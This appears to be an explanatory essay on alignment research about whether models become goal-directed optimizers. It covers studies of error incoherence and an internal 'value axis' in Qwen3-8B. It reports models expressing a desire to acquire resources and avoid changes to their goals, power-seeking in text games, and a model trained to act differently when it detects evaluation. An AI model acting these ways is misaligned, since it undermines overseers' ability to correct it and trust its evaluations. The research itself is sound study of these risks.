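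Ngo and colleagues cite some evidence that goal-like tendencies grow with training. In one study, larger language models and those with more training on human feedback gave answers that expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals, though these answers could reflect the character the models were simulating. In another, models trained to maximize their score in text-based social games took the most power-seeking actions, but power may have been a good way to score in those games. Neither study shows that the tendency would carry over to tasks where power brought no reward.

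### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a capable model has a wrong goal and pursues it competently, its failures should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all from variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

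The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

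Allowing models more reasoning, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers reduced it much more, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers while leaving the bias unchanged. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and average over several attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general knowledge questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy.

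One experiment by Hägele and colleagues is directly about internal optimizers. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimization program as it searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^\top A\,(x-b),$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and $A$ determines the shape of the bowl. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the search harder. The transformers learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with all the numbers written out as digits. The researchers then let each transformer take a series of steps from its own predictions.

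Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Each prediction starts from where the previous one ended, so small errors accumulate unless something corrects them.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a system could behave over time exactly optimize a fixed objective. But exact arithmetic and perfect grammar are also rare among possible behaviors, and training can get a network close enough to either for most purposes. Everyone in this debate can accept what the argument shows, which is that optimization will not arise by accident.

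### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will cause accidents more often by behaving unpredictably than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their measurements may not justify this prediction, for several reasons.

Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 8 to 3, but incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

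The measurements also do not separate goals from skill. A chess player who always wants to win may lose each game through a different blunder. The measurements would count those errors as incoherent, even though the player's goal never changed. But a model that never carries the 1 when adding makes consistent errors without pursuing any goal. The bowl experiment resembles the chess example, because the larger transformers had mostly learned the right objective but still varied in how well they reached it.

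Most importantly, the tasks gave models little opportunity to show a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. A model may miss the objective it was trained on, or that objective may differ from what its developers wanted. They believe the second source was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in tasks with badly chosen objectives, as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The arguments by Ngo and colleagues and by Cotra are mostly about such tasks.

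The results are better evidence against a different assumption, that a network which has learned what to aim for will also pursue it competently over many steps. In the bowl experiment, networks trained to copy an optimizer became imperfect optimizers. But they had practised only single steps from the original optimizer's positions. Reinforcement learning on a network's own mistakes might teach it to correct them.

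### An internal estimate of success

A search needs a way to judge how well its current attempt is going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a judgement in the language model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as containing a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. A player that has worked out the requirement might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." For this rewrite, they subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from those after it. They averaged this difference over all the conversations to get a direction they call the *value axis*.

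The axis also tracked success in tasks unrelated to this game. On competition mathematics problems, the activations were further along the axis when the model later said it thought its answer was correct. Their position on it dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "wait" and changed its approach. Correct programs scored higher than versions with bugs or shuffled lines.

When Jiang and colleagues then pushed the activations towards high value, the model backtracked less and wrote fewer comments in its programs. Pushing them towards low value had the opposite effects. The axis is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product. It appears to influence when the model gives up on one approach and tries another, which is a necessary part of search in written reasoning.

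Other work supports the general finding. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that a model's internal signals predict its scores on new problems better than the length of its responses does. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a small number of activations contain information about expected success and, on average, predict it better than models' stated confidence does.

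An estimate of success is still not a goal. It can help an agent pursue many different goals, as a fuel gauge helps a driver decide when to stop, whatever the destination. If the value axis measures progress towards whatever the prompt asks for, we would expect to find it in an agent that takes its goals from its input.

To test whether training could attach value to something more lasting, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of options. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21 per cent of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36 per cent afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the preferred words gained about 25 times as much value as other words did. When the researchers asked some of these models to use their preferred word in a program's variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with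 fewer comments, as if more confident in their solution. Models trained to avoid a word did the reverse.

Rewarding something in training in one setting therefore affected the models' behaviour in another setting where it was irrelevant. But the models didn't add grapefruit to their programs unprompted, and raising the value of an option in the user's list didn't make a model choose it more often. The axis seems to reflect a model's estimate of how well it is doing rather than its goals. Fine-tuning on one set of test questions also raised the value of answers to similar questions, but not to questions from a different mathematics test.

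The result closest to reward-seeking comes from a larger model. Other researchers had trained it to recognize a fictional company, Wood Labs, as an evaluator of AI, and to write programs differently when it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues constructed a value axis for this model too. Before the training, prompts that mentioned Wood Labs and prompts from ordinary use had similar values. After it, the Wood Labs prompts scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher. The model may have come to associate evaluation with reward, an expectation that could carry over to new tasks. Jiang and colleagues also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that evaluations had given this model a clearer standard to meet. Testing evaluation prompts with no clear standard would help distinguish these explanations.
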